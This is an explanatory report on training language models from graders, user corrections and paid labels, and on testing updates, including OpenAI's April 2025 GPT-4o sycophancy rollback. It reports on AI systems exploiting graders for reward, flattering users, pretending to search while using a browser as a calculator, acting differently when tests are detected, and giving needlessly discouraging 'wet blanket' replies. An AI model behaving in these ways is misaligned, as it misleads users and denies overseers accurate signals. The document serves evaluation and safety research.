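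A fixed grader also keeps the same gaps throughout training, and the model can learn to exploit them. If a test suite misses a type of bug, training will reward code with that bug every time. Cursor's Composer, for instance, learned to make broken tool calls because its grader ignored them. Developers can fix such gaps when they find them, but a model may also learn the more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that.

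Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for this in OpenAI's o3. They took several checkpoints from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks and computed

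grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader likes them − share when the grader dislikes them

If the shares were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 points. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains that setting the grader against another authority matters because a model that believed only that graders like comprehensions might assume that users like them too.

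The gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps stayed small when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. Whether it kept the promise depended heavily on whether the documents had taught it that graders reward honesty or finished tasks.

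To check the method, the researchers applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. But the effect may not occur in every training run. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it.

Long and varied training could plausibly have this effect because a trick such as skipping a difficult test earns reward in only one kind of task, whereas working out what the grader wants can earn reward in all of them. *Physics of RL* finds in a toy mathematical model that enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. The reasoning, like Ding's, is that whatever many tasks reinforce together grows fastest. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij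 et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It argues that such measurements would let researchers compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

Better graders would not entirely solve this problem. Højmark and colleagues note that even with a perfect grader, a model that behaves well only to get high grades may behave differently when nobody seems to be grading it.

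### Warning signs and a stopping rule

Several signs of training collapse need no labels:

- **The reward stops rising near its maximum.** Rahman and colleagues treat 99% of the highest reward as saturation and found that further training usually added little.
- **Answers become shorter or more repetitive.** In Lu and colleagues' plain-confidence run, the most frequent word made up 9.1% of an average answer at the best checkpoint and 11.5% at the end.
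- **Different questions start to get the same answer.** This is the extreme case in Ding's simulations.
- **More answers lack a usable result.** In Wilson and colleagues' majority-vote run, the share of answers that a program could read fell from 84% to 75% between steps 8 and 20, while the accuracy of the majority stayed flat.

None of these signs shows whether the model is becoming surer of right answers or wrong ones. He and colleagues propose counting the steps until fewer than 1% of the model's rewards are correct. They found that models that took longer to reach this point also gained more from training with true labels. They describe the measure as label-free, but checking whether a reward is correct requires the true answer. The measure can be used to compare models, but it comes too late to save a run because almost all the rewards are wrong by then.

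A developer therefore needs a small set of true labels to decide when to stop. A simple rule could work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer sets aside 600 questions with known answers, similar to those that users ask, and splits them into two halves. The model never trains on either half.
2. Every 10 steps, the developer saves a checkpoint and measures its accuracy on the first 300 questions.
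3. Training stops if accuracy is at least 4 points below its best level in two measurements in a row, or if ten measurements pass without a new best.
4. The developer goes back to the best checkpoint and measures it on the other 300 questions.

The 4-point margin allows for chance. If a tenth of the 300 answers switch between right and wrong from one checkpoint to another, chance alone will typically move accuracy by about 1.8 points. The second half is necessary because the best of many noisy measurements is usually a little above the true value.

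How often a developer should measure the model depends on the reward. In Lu and colleagues' plain-confidence run, accuracy fell from its peak to zero in 50 steps, so a check every 100 steps could have missed the useful model. A developer who repeats the whole cycle should also replace some of the 300 questions each time. Otherwise, they will gradually select versions that happen to do well on those questions.

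## Deciding where outside labels and user corrections are still needed

A developer can use a few hundred questions with known answers to decide when to stop training. With more outside labels, the developer can also correct the training itself. Labelling every question would be too expensive, so it makes sense to buy labels for the questions where the model's own judgement is least reliable. User corrections cost nothing to collect, but the developer needs to filter them before they can safely change the assistant for everyone.

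### Buying labels where a mistake would do most harm

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, present CARE, a method for combining majority votes with a limited number of true labels. In the main experiments, the developer could buy labels for 20% of the questions. For Qwen3-8B-Base, each training step used 64 maths problems:

1. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
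2. A small classifier estimates the probability that each pseudo-label is right. Its inputs include the split of the votes, the length of the answers and the model's internal state at the end of each one.
3. The program keeps the 16 pseudo-labels that look most reliable, and gives less weight to those with lower estimates.
4. For the remaining problems, a second classifier estimates how much a wrong pseudo-label would distort training. The developer buys true labels for the 13 or so problems with the highest estimates.
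5. The program drops the other 35 problems and trains the model on the rest. Both classifiers also learn from the new labels.

The measure of distortion depends on how this kind of reinforcement learning uses rewards. It converts each reward into an advantage, which is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. Each problem has eight advantages under the pseudo-label and eight under the true label, and

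gap = √(sum of the squared differences between the two sets of advantages)

The table applies this formula to the question about South Africa's president.

| Eight answers | Pseudo-label | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Ramaphosa, 3 Zuma | Ramaphosa | 0 |
| 5 Zuma, 3 Mbeki | Zuma | 2.83 |
| 5 Zuma, 1 Ramaphosa, 2 Mbeki | Zuma | 4.88 |
| 5 Zuma, 3 Ramaphosa | Zuma | 5.66 |

In the second row, the true label gives all eight answers a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from it. Dropping the question would prevent the same harm without requiring a label. In the last row, the true label exactly reverses the update, so a label is most useful there. The gap is unknown until the label is collected, so the second classifier estimates how many minority answers are right and calculates an expected gap.

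The next table gives average scores for Qwen3-8B-Base on six sets of competition maths problems and on knights-and-knaves puzzles.

| True labels bought | Maths | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 25.39 | 12.42 |
| None | 36.52 | 9.35 |
| 20%, at random | 35.46 | 10.54 |
| 20%, those with the largest true gaps | 39.51 | 82.94 |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 43.59 | 90.96 |
| All | 44.59 | 92.71 |

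In maths, CARE achieved 88% of the improvement from buying all the labels instead of none. The share was 55% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 71% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. On the puzzles, training on majority votes alone made the 8-billion-parameter model worse.

### Why random buying did not help

Suppose 40 of 100 pseudo-labels are wrong. Getting outside labels for 20 randomly chosen questions will correct about eight errors, since about 12 of those questions already had the right answer. The model then trains on the remaining 32 or so errors, which can make its next votes worse and lead to training collapse. In a separate test, Wang, Lu and colleagues randomly chose questions to label only from those with wrong pseudo-labels, and training still collapsed.

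The pseudo-labels left in the data seem to have been the main problem. Random buying and the other selection rules, including the one that used the true gaps, worked better when the model trained only on the true labels. CARE still beat most of these simpler versions, but much of its eight-point lead over random buying in maths probably came from discarding doubtful pseudo-labels. A developer without the two classifiers could get some of the benefit by training on the bought labels alone.

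These experiments covered only mathematics and logic, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The labels came from an answer key, so they were instant and presumably almost always right. With real annotators, two passes through the 17,398 maths problems would take up to about 7,000 labels, at $1 or more each, and training would have to wait for them at every step. After a warm-up period, CARE also never requests a label for a pseudo-label that its classifiers judge reliable, so the error rate among those pseudo-labels is unknown. A developer could estimate it by spending part of the labelling budget on a random sample of them.

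CARE wouldn't find the errors the model is most certain about. If all eight answers name Zuma, they all get the same reward under either label, so every advantage is 0 and so is the gap. A true label wouldn't help this form of training either, because none of the eight answers is right and can be reinforced. Someone has to notice that the name is outdated and supply the new one, and that may well be a user.

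Other researchers have applied similar budgets to tasks without exact answers. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study how to divide a fixed sum between true labels and judgements of which AI output is better. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) assigns people to selected comparisons and leaves the rest to AI, aiming to represent different groups' preferences accurately. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a labelling system for online shopping data. The system estimates whether a model can label a case directly, needs to reason first or is unreliable either way, and sends the unreliable cases to people.

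### Separating errors from personal taste

A user can give several kinds of feedback in one message, for example: "It's Ramaphosa, not Zuma. Compare his job to a ship captain's. And write me a poem about Cape Town." Li and colleagues have the model split such a message into parts and consider whether a fully correct answer to the original request could leave each part out.

- **The name** is necessary, so the assistant should learn it as part of its default answer.
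- **The comparison** is compatible with the request but optional, so the assistant should use it only where it fits.
- **The poem** is a separate request, so the assistant should learn nothing from it about the original question.

Qwen3-8B sorted 15,000 real exchanges this way and classified 19.4% of the parts as necessary, 42.9% as optional and 37.7% as unusable. (Don-Yehiya and colleagues' figure of 47.9% is for complaints that apply to everyone, and they had told their model to ignore new requests.)

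The researchers then trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. The first learns the necessary parts by rescoring old answers, much as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' method. The second takes each new answer from the first and either leaves it unchanged or suggests a small change. On every test, it changed fewer than 20% of answers.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | IFEval (explicit instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
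|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 |
| Rescoring with the whole message | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 |
| Necessary parts only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 62.2 |
| Necessary and optional parts in one adapter | 82.9 | 44.6 | 62.2 |
| Necessary and optional parts in separate adapters | 86.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 |

Adding optional requests to the default behaviour removed nearly all of the gain. This supports keeping personal taste out of updates that affect everyone, although the evidence from a second model, Ministral3-14B, is weaker. There, using one adapter for both kinds of feedback did slightly better than discarding the optional parts, but separate adapters were still best. Kleine Buening and colleagues found small gains for Qwen3-8B from whole messages, so the losses in the second row may depend on the conversations or training settings.

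### Confirming the claim

In Li and colleagues' method, the model classifies corrections without consulting any outside source, so its classification doesn't show that a correction is true. A separate LLM judge agreed with 83 to 85% of the model's classifications of real feedback, but the judge saw only the request and the user's point. If a user insists that the president is Zuma, a model with outdated knowledge may well classify the claim as necessary.

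Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, call a related problem the signal-or-noise dilemma. Feedback that differs greatly from what the model expects may contain something it needs to learn, or it may be a mistake, and the model can't reliably tell which. Their system, UNO, tries to limit the damage:

1. The model turns users' feedback into short rules, such as "explain technical terms", and rewrites the old answers to follow them. Each old answer and its revision form a preference pair.
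2. The program groups similar requests and rules. For each request, the model guesses the rules without seeing the feedback, and a smaller model measures how far the guesses are from the real ones.
3. If the guesses are close on average, the program trains an adapter on the group's pairs with DPO. An LLM judge that knows the real rules compares its answers with the original model's, and the program keeps the adapter only if it wins more than 53% of the time.
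4. For all other groups, the program trains a critic to predict what users would object to. The original model then revises its answers using the critic's suggestions.

In tests with simulated users on four groups of tasks, UNO raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 64.3 to 66.9, while ordinary DPO on all the pairs lowered it to 63.0. For phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, UNO raised the score from 60.6 to 63.6 and ordinary DPO lowered it to 56.0.

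Both the grouping and the test after training helped protect the model. Without grouping, Qwen3-8B scored 71.0 on tasks with short inputs and long outputs, compared with 77.1 for the full system and 74.4 before training. Wang, Su and colleagues found that the test would have rejected the bad adapters even without the comparison of guessed and real rules, and that the comparison mainly saved computing power. However, the test used the original model as the judge and the users' rules as the main standard, so it could approve an adapter that had learned an error in those rules.

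An external check can remove more of the users' mistakes. In the earlier example, users correctly disputed 5,000 answers and wrongly disputed 4,500, so 53% of their complaints were right. A check that catches 80% of mistaken complaints and rejects 10% of sound ones would leave 4,500 sound complaints and 900 mistaken ones, so 83% of the remaining complaints would be right. A search of official records could do much better on facts such as who is president.

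Validated corrections can also help with questions that nobody has corrected. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026), a system received corrections on 299 questions about clinical trials and used them to write and validate 24 small programs for calculating results. On 1,201 other questions, the share of calculated values that were correct rose from 84.6% to 92.6%. In a second test, with corrections from only half the trials, accuracy on the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%. These corrections came from reference answers, so they were more reliable than corrections from ordinary users would be.

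### Choosing the kind of update

Some corrections can take effect without any training. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues, 2026) describes FLARE, a system built at Intel. FLARE puts factual corrections in a store that the assistant searches before it answers, and turns advice about style into instructions. On 30 questions about recent events, it raised the average score given by an LLM judge from 3.06 to 3.91 out of 5.

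One FLARE example closely resembles the Zuma case. The assistant names Joe Biden as US president, the user replies "Wrong, it is Donald Trump", and FLARE stores a statement, dated 2025, that Trump is president. FLARE merges conflicting entries but does not check claims against an independent source, so a mistaken user could add a false statement that other users would then see.

A false entry in a store is easy to delete, but removing an error from the weights takes more training. A developer could therefore put a confirmed correction in the store first and include it in the next weight update if many people ask about it. A user's personal preference belongs in that user's memory or instructions. A claim that nobody can confirm shouldn't change the answers other people get.

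### How the sources compare

The entries below describe typical cases, and a particular product may differ.

| | User corrections | Internal checks | Tests and documents (external checks) | Paid labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A small share of errors, mainly common and visible ones | Every answer | Answers that a program can test or a record can confirm | Only the answers the developer pays for |
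| Noise | High, with many mistaken complaints and new requests | Moderate, and repeated votes reduce it | Low, apart from failed searches and unreliable tests | Moderate, especially on questions of taste |
| Bias | Towards agreeable answers and the needs of heavy users | Towards the model's own misconceptions | Towards whatever the tests or documents omit | Towards the annotators' shared views, or those of an AI they rely on |
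| Cost | Free to collect, but filtering takes work | Computing power only | Work to set up, then little per answer | Often $1 or more each |
| Delay | Seconds to months | Seconds | Usually seconds or minutes | Often days or weeks |
| Openness to manipulation | High, because anyone can complain | The model can learn to exploit its own judgement | The model can exploit gaps, and outsiders can alter some documents | Low for outsiders, but annotators can cut corners |
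| Privacy | Needs the user's conversation | No extra person has to read the answer | A search may reveal private details | Annotators may read private conversations |

Paid labels may be less safe for difficult cases than they look, because annotators now often have AI assistance. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyses labelling in which accuracy depends on how much effort people put into checking an AI's suggestion. Its scheme includes tasks on which the AI is deliberately wrong. Without such tests, a developer may pay human rates for labels that annotators copied from the AI. People and AI can also share a bias without copying each other, in which case a second opinion from someone with the same bias would add little. *JABER* (2026) proposes a method for choosing the next quality check in that situation.

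### Permission to train on conversations

A correction such as "No, it's Ramaphosa" makes sense only with the conversation around it, so the developer needs permission to use both. OpenAI and Anthropic train on consumer chats unless the user opts out.

By default, OpenAI trains on conversations from personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts but not on those from business customers, and opting out affects only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*.

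Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they opted in. It then switched to training on them unless the user opts out, as Wheeler (2025) reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic privacy policy superseded capture* indicates that the opt-out still applied under the policy of July 8, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*, the company keeps new and resumed chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. It doesn't use deleted chats for future training. It also excludes incognito chats and files from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies those files into the conversation.

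Rating an answer can override a user's choice to opt out. OpenAI lets people who have opted out still use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but a click covers the entire conversation. Anthropic may also use content that users report through its feedback tools after opting out, as Wheeler notes. Someone who objects to one sentence could therefore also share medical details from earlier in the chat.

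These rules affect which errors a developer hears about. By default, OpenAI excludes most business conversations from its training data, so that data will probably under-represent mistakes in payroll or contract work. Tests and paid labels on invented examples can fill some of that gap without using customers' data.

### A failed test, a disputed fact and a complaint about tone

Suppose a user asks the assistant for a program that names South Africa's president on any date. The user enters March 1, 2018, gets "Jacob Zuma" and complains. The developer should settle this case by running a test, which can reproduce the failure in seconds and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code. The user supplies the date, which the existing tests may not have covered. The expected answer should come from an official list of presidents, since a test written by the assistant might contain the same mistake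 as its program. The developer can then reward new versions of the program that pass the test, provided the model can't edit the test.

Suppose the assistant says that Zuma is president of South Africa. One user objects that it is Ramaphosa, and another insists that Zuma is right. The developer should check a current official record, because a majority vote among the model's answers may repeat an outdated fact, and a majority of users may share the same mistake. The developer can still use the number of complaints to decide what to look up first. Once the record confirms Ramaphosa, the developer can add his name to the document store and fine-tune on the right answer. The second user's claim shouldn't enter the training data as a correction, but it could be used to test whether the assistant keeps a correct answer when someone contradicts it. If official records were missing or conflicting,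 the developer could pay an expert to investigate.

Finally, suppose the assistant correctly answers "Cyril Ramaphosa" and the user finds the reply curt. Developers can't use a test or document to determine how friendly it should have been, so the user should decide for their own conversations, and the assistant can store that preference in its memory. If many people make the same complaint, the developer can pay annotators from varied backgrounds to compare the short reply with a warmer one. With 200 comparisons, a 60% preference for the warmer reply would have a margin of error of about 7 points, enough to suggest that most people prefer it. Both replies should contain the same facts, so that the assistant doesn't learn to be less accurate in order to sound warmer.

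## Testing an update before and after release

Training on confirmed corrections can fix the errors they describe but make the assistant worse at something else. Developers therefore run several checks on each new version, usually starting with those that don't involve users.

| Check | What the developer does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Asks questions with known answers that the model never trained on | Tone, and subjects that the questions leave out |
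| Behaviour tests | Measures a named fault, such as sycophancy | Faults that nobody has named |
| Expert trials | Asks experienced testers to talk to the model | Rare faults, and those that appear only after weeks of use |
| Replay | Has the new model answer messages from past conversations | How users would respond to it |
| Limited release | Gives the model to a small share of users | Harm that users don't notice, or even enjoy |
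| Monitoring | Measures faults after release and reads complaints | Faults that nobody measures or reports |

### Tests of accuracy and behaviour

A higher average score can hide new mistakes, as it did for Xu and colleagues' self-trained model. A developer should therefore give the old and new versions the same questions and count the answers that change from right to wrong.

User corrections are a good source of test questions. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update to ChatGPT, one test set consists of conversations that users flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate on it was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. The reduction was similar on two sets that didn't depend on user flags, so the choice of conversations probably doesn't explain it. OpenAI warns that none of the three sets measures how often errors occur in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose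 prompts on which models tend to fail.

Two behaviour tests of the same fault can give different results. Anthropic had one Claude model play a user over dozens of exchanges with the model being tested, while another graded the conversation for sycophancy. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 all scored 70 to 85% lower for sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic then had the new models continue real conversations between users and older Claude models, treating the earlier replies as their own. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of these conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%.

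Anthropic didn't pick only conversations in which the older model had gone wrong, so some may have needed little correction. But that can't explain why the three models differed. Anthropic attributes the differences to training, which encouraged Haiku to push back, sometimes more than users liked, and reduced this tendency in Opus.

Developers also need to test for the opposite fault, replies that are too discouraging or moralizing. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more of these "wet blanket" replies.

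### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran most of these checks on an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and still released a version that flattered its users. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

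An invented example shows how an extra reward can have this effect. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total is

reward = main score + *w* × rating score

where *w* is the weight on ratings. With *w* = 0.2, the honest reply wins by 0.88 to 0.78. With *w* = 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 1.05 to 1.00, and training will make flattery more likely even though the main reward hasn't changed.

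The new version did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which don't involve live users. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites four employees who said that these users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily.

Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

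No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems. The company had to weigh the testers' impressions against good test results and positive reactions from users. It chose to launch, and later called this the wrong decision. Events then moved quickly:

- **Thursday and Friday, April 24 and 25:** OpenAI released the update to all users.
- **Saturday and Sunday:** Staff monitored early use, including user feedback. By Sunday they had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the harm.
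- **Monday, April 28:** OpenAI began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Complaints had started immediately. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

User feedback therefore both misled OpenAI and helped expose the fault. The ratings and the A/B test recorded whether people liked the answers, while users who complained described what was wrong with the answers. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's "most vocal users", so we can't infer that the average user disliked the model.

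### What OpenAI measured afterwards

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural faults block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the next step. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored the sycophancy of replies to realistic conversations and used the scores as a reward in training. It then measured sycophancy in two ways:

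- **Offline**, on a fixed set of messages that could provoke a bad response, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. Lower is better.
- **In live traffic**, during early A/B tests, a random sample of replies from the fast model contained 69% less sycophancy than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less for paid users.

The fast model's offline score fell by 64%, close to the improvement in live traffic. The similarity is encouraging for offline tests, though it is only one comparison. OpenAI doesn't give the live rates, so we don't know how much sycophancy remained. A 75% fall from 4% would leave 1%, but the same fall from 20% would leave 5%.

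### Why testing needs a separate grader

OpenAI also doesn't say whether the same grader produced both the training reward and the test scores. If it did, the figures may overstate the improvement, because the faults that remain after training will tend to be those the grader can't detect.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are sycophantic, of which 40 contain open flattery and 10 agree with a false claim in measured language. The grader detects only the flattery. After training against this grader, open flattery falls to 4 replies, but measured agreement with false claims rises to 20. The grader's count falls by 90%, while the true number of sycophantic replies falls by only 52%, from 50 to 24. Running the same grader on new conversations wouldn't reveal the difference.

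The developer therefore needs at least one grader that wasn't used in training and, as with any verifier, human labels to calibrate it. The human labels can be wrong too. When OpenAI compared its factuality grader for GPT-5 with people, the grader and the people agreed on 75% of claims, and a closer look at the disagreements suggested that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did.

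A different model from the same company may not be an independent enough judge. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used an OpenAI model to judge replies from 15 models from four companies. They worried that it was "marking its own homework", so they repeated the comparison with OpenAI's o3 as the judge. Only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. The ranking is therefore less likely to reflect a quirk of one judge, but both judges could still favour OpenAI's models. Better evidence comes from Petri, a testing tool built at Anthropic that uses invented conversations. Its ranking matched theirs on 53 of the 55 pairs among the 11 models that both methods covered.

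### Replaying past conversations

A developer can estimate how common a fault will be by replaying a random sample of recent conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI in four steps:

1. A program picks random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations and keeps each conversation up to that point.
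2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Automatic graders look for 20 kinds of fault, such as making up facts or lying about using a tool. The share of replies with each fault is the forecast.
4. After release, the same graders measure the faults in live conversations.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They removed identifying details. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attachments, so the forecasts may be less accurate for those uses.

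For faults whose live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them, was right in 7. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), replay's median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

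But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that every fault would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. That assumption was hard to beat because many rates had barely changed. Some forecasts were also far off. Replay predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and live systems, which engineers can probably reduce.

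The 20 faults didn't include sycophancy. The closest was emotional reliance, which Williams and colleagues forecast at 10.6 cases per 100,000, slightly below the previous model's 12.6. The actual rate was 32.1. A developer worried about another sycophantic update like GPT-4o's should probably not rely on replay alone.

One advantage of replay is that models rarely identify it as a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. This difference matters if a model behaves better when it detects a test.

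Replay is harder with assistants that act as well as talk. A developer can't let an untested model issue real refunds, so the refund system has to be simulated. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a customer-service company's simulations, in which tools that change records return invented results. It reports that the simulations caught failed tool calls before release but didn't test delays, stored records or the real systems' behaviour. OpenAI has had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original conversation and the code as it stood at the time. A judge shown a real run and a simulated one, and asked to pick the real one, chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to chance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Astra received about half as many flags for serious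 misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

A developer without permission to replay its own users' conversations can replay public ones, but its forecasts will probably be less accurate. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with public conversations from WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. A developer can also replay only conversations that users have chosen to share. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes such a test, which used conversations that people had sent through the feedback button and in which older models had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6. Developers can use these conversations to test for a known weakness, but not to estimate how common it is.

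### How many conversations a trial needs

Before a limited release, the developer has to decide how small a change it wants to detect. Suppose 2% of the old version's replies are sycophantic, and the developer wants to know if the new version raises this to 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size (the power). With one reply from each conversation,

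conversations per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

In groups of this size, the developer would expect about 76 sycophantic replies from the old version and 115 from the new one. The calculation treats conversations as independent, so each should come from a different user.

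The sample-size estimate also assumes a perfect grader. If the grader catches 80% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 2% of the others, the measured rates will be 3.56% and 4.34% instead of 2% and 3%. The gap is smaller and the background rate higher, so the developer needs about 9,800 conversations in each group. Testing for many faults at once also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

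These numbers are small for a service like ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. The GPT-4o trial failed because it measured ratings, preferences and usage, which a sycophantic model can improve. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Detecting changes in rare faults takes far larger trials. In GPT-5.4's live traffic, about 3.7 replies per 100,000 broke OpenAI's rules on self-harm. A trial would need about 640,000 replies in each group to detect a doubling of that rate.

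In simulated conversations designed to be difficult, 9.9% of messages from GPT-5.6 Sol, the August 2026 update, broke the self-harm rules, up from 3.3% for the previous model. OpenAI saw no increase in its live experiments and released the model, promising to investigate the difference. Unlike the GPT-4o trial, these experiments measured the violations directly. But OpenAI doesn't report their size, and a small trial could easily miss an increase in such rare violations.

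### Monitoring and rollback

After release, the developer can keep running the graders on a random sample of live replies, where consent allows. Comparing the weeks before and after release can mislead, because people use the assistant differently from week to week. For many of the faults that Williams and colleagues tracked, rates varied more within one version than between successive versions. Keeping a small group of users on the old version for a few weeks gives a fairer comparison. A company that releases new versions as often as Cursor does would have trouble catching harm that develops slowly this way.

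Monitoring finds only what the developer looks for. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations in early 2025, but not for signs of psychological distress. One of the first warnings came in March, when people wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about incredible conversations with ChatGPT, which they said understood them as no person ever had. These users weren't complaining, so a count of complaints would have missed them. Someone has to read a sample of users' messages, including the enthusiastic ones.

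The developer should decide before release what would trigger a rollback, for example a sycophancy rate one percentage point above the old version's. It needs to keep the old version ready to run. Changing the standing instructions, as OpenAI did that Sunday night, is faster than a rollback, but the company notes that this affects a model's behaviour less than further training does.

A rollback helps only if the earlier version is better. The version OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was one of the versions Altman had called "too sycophant-y and annoying", although OpenAI described it as more balanced. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Developers should therefore test older versions for a newly found fault before choosing which one to restore.
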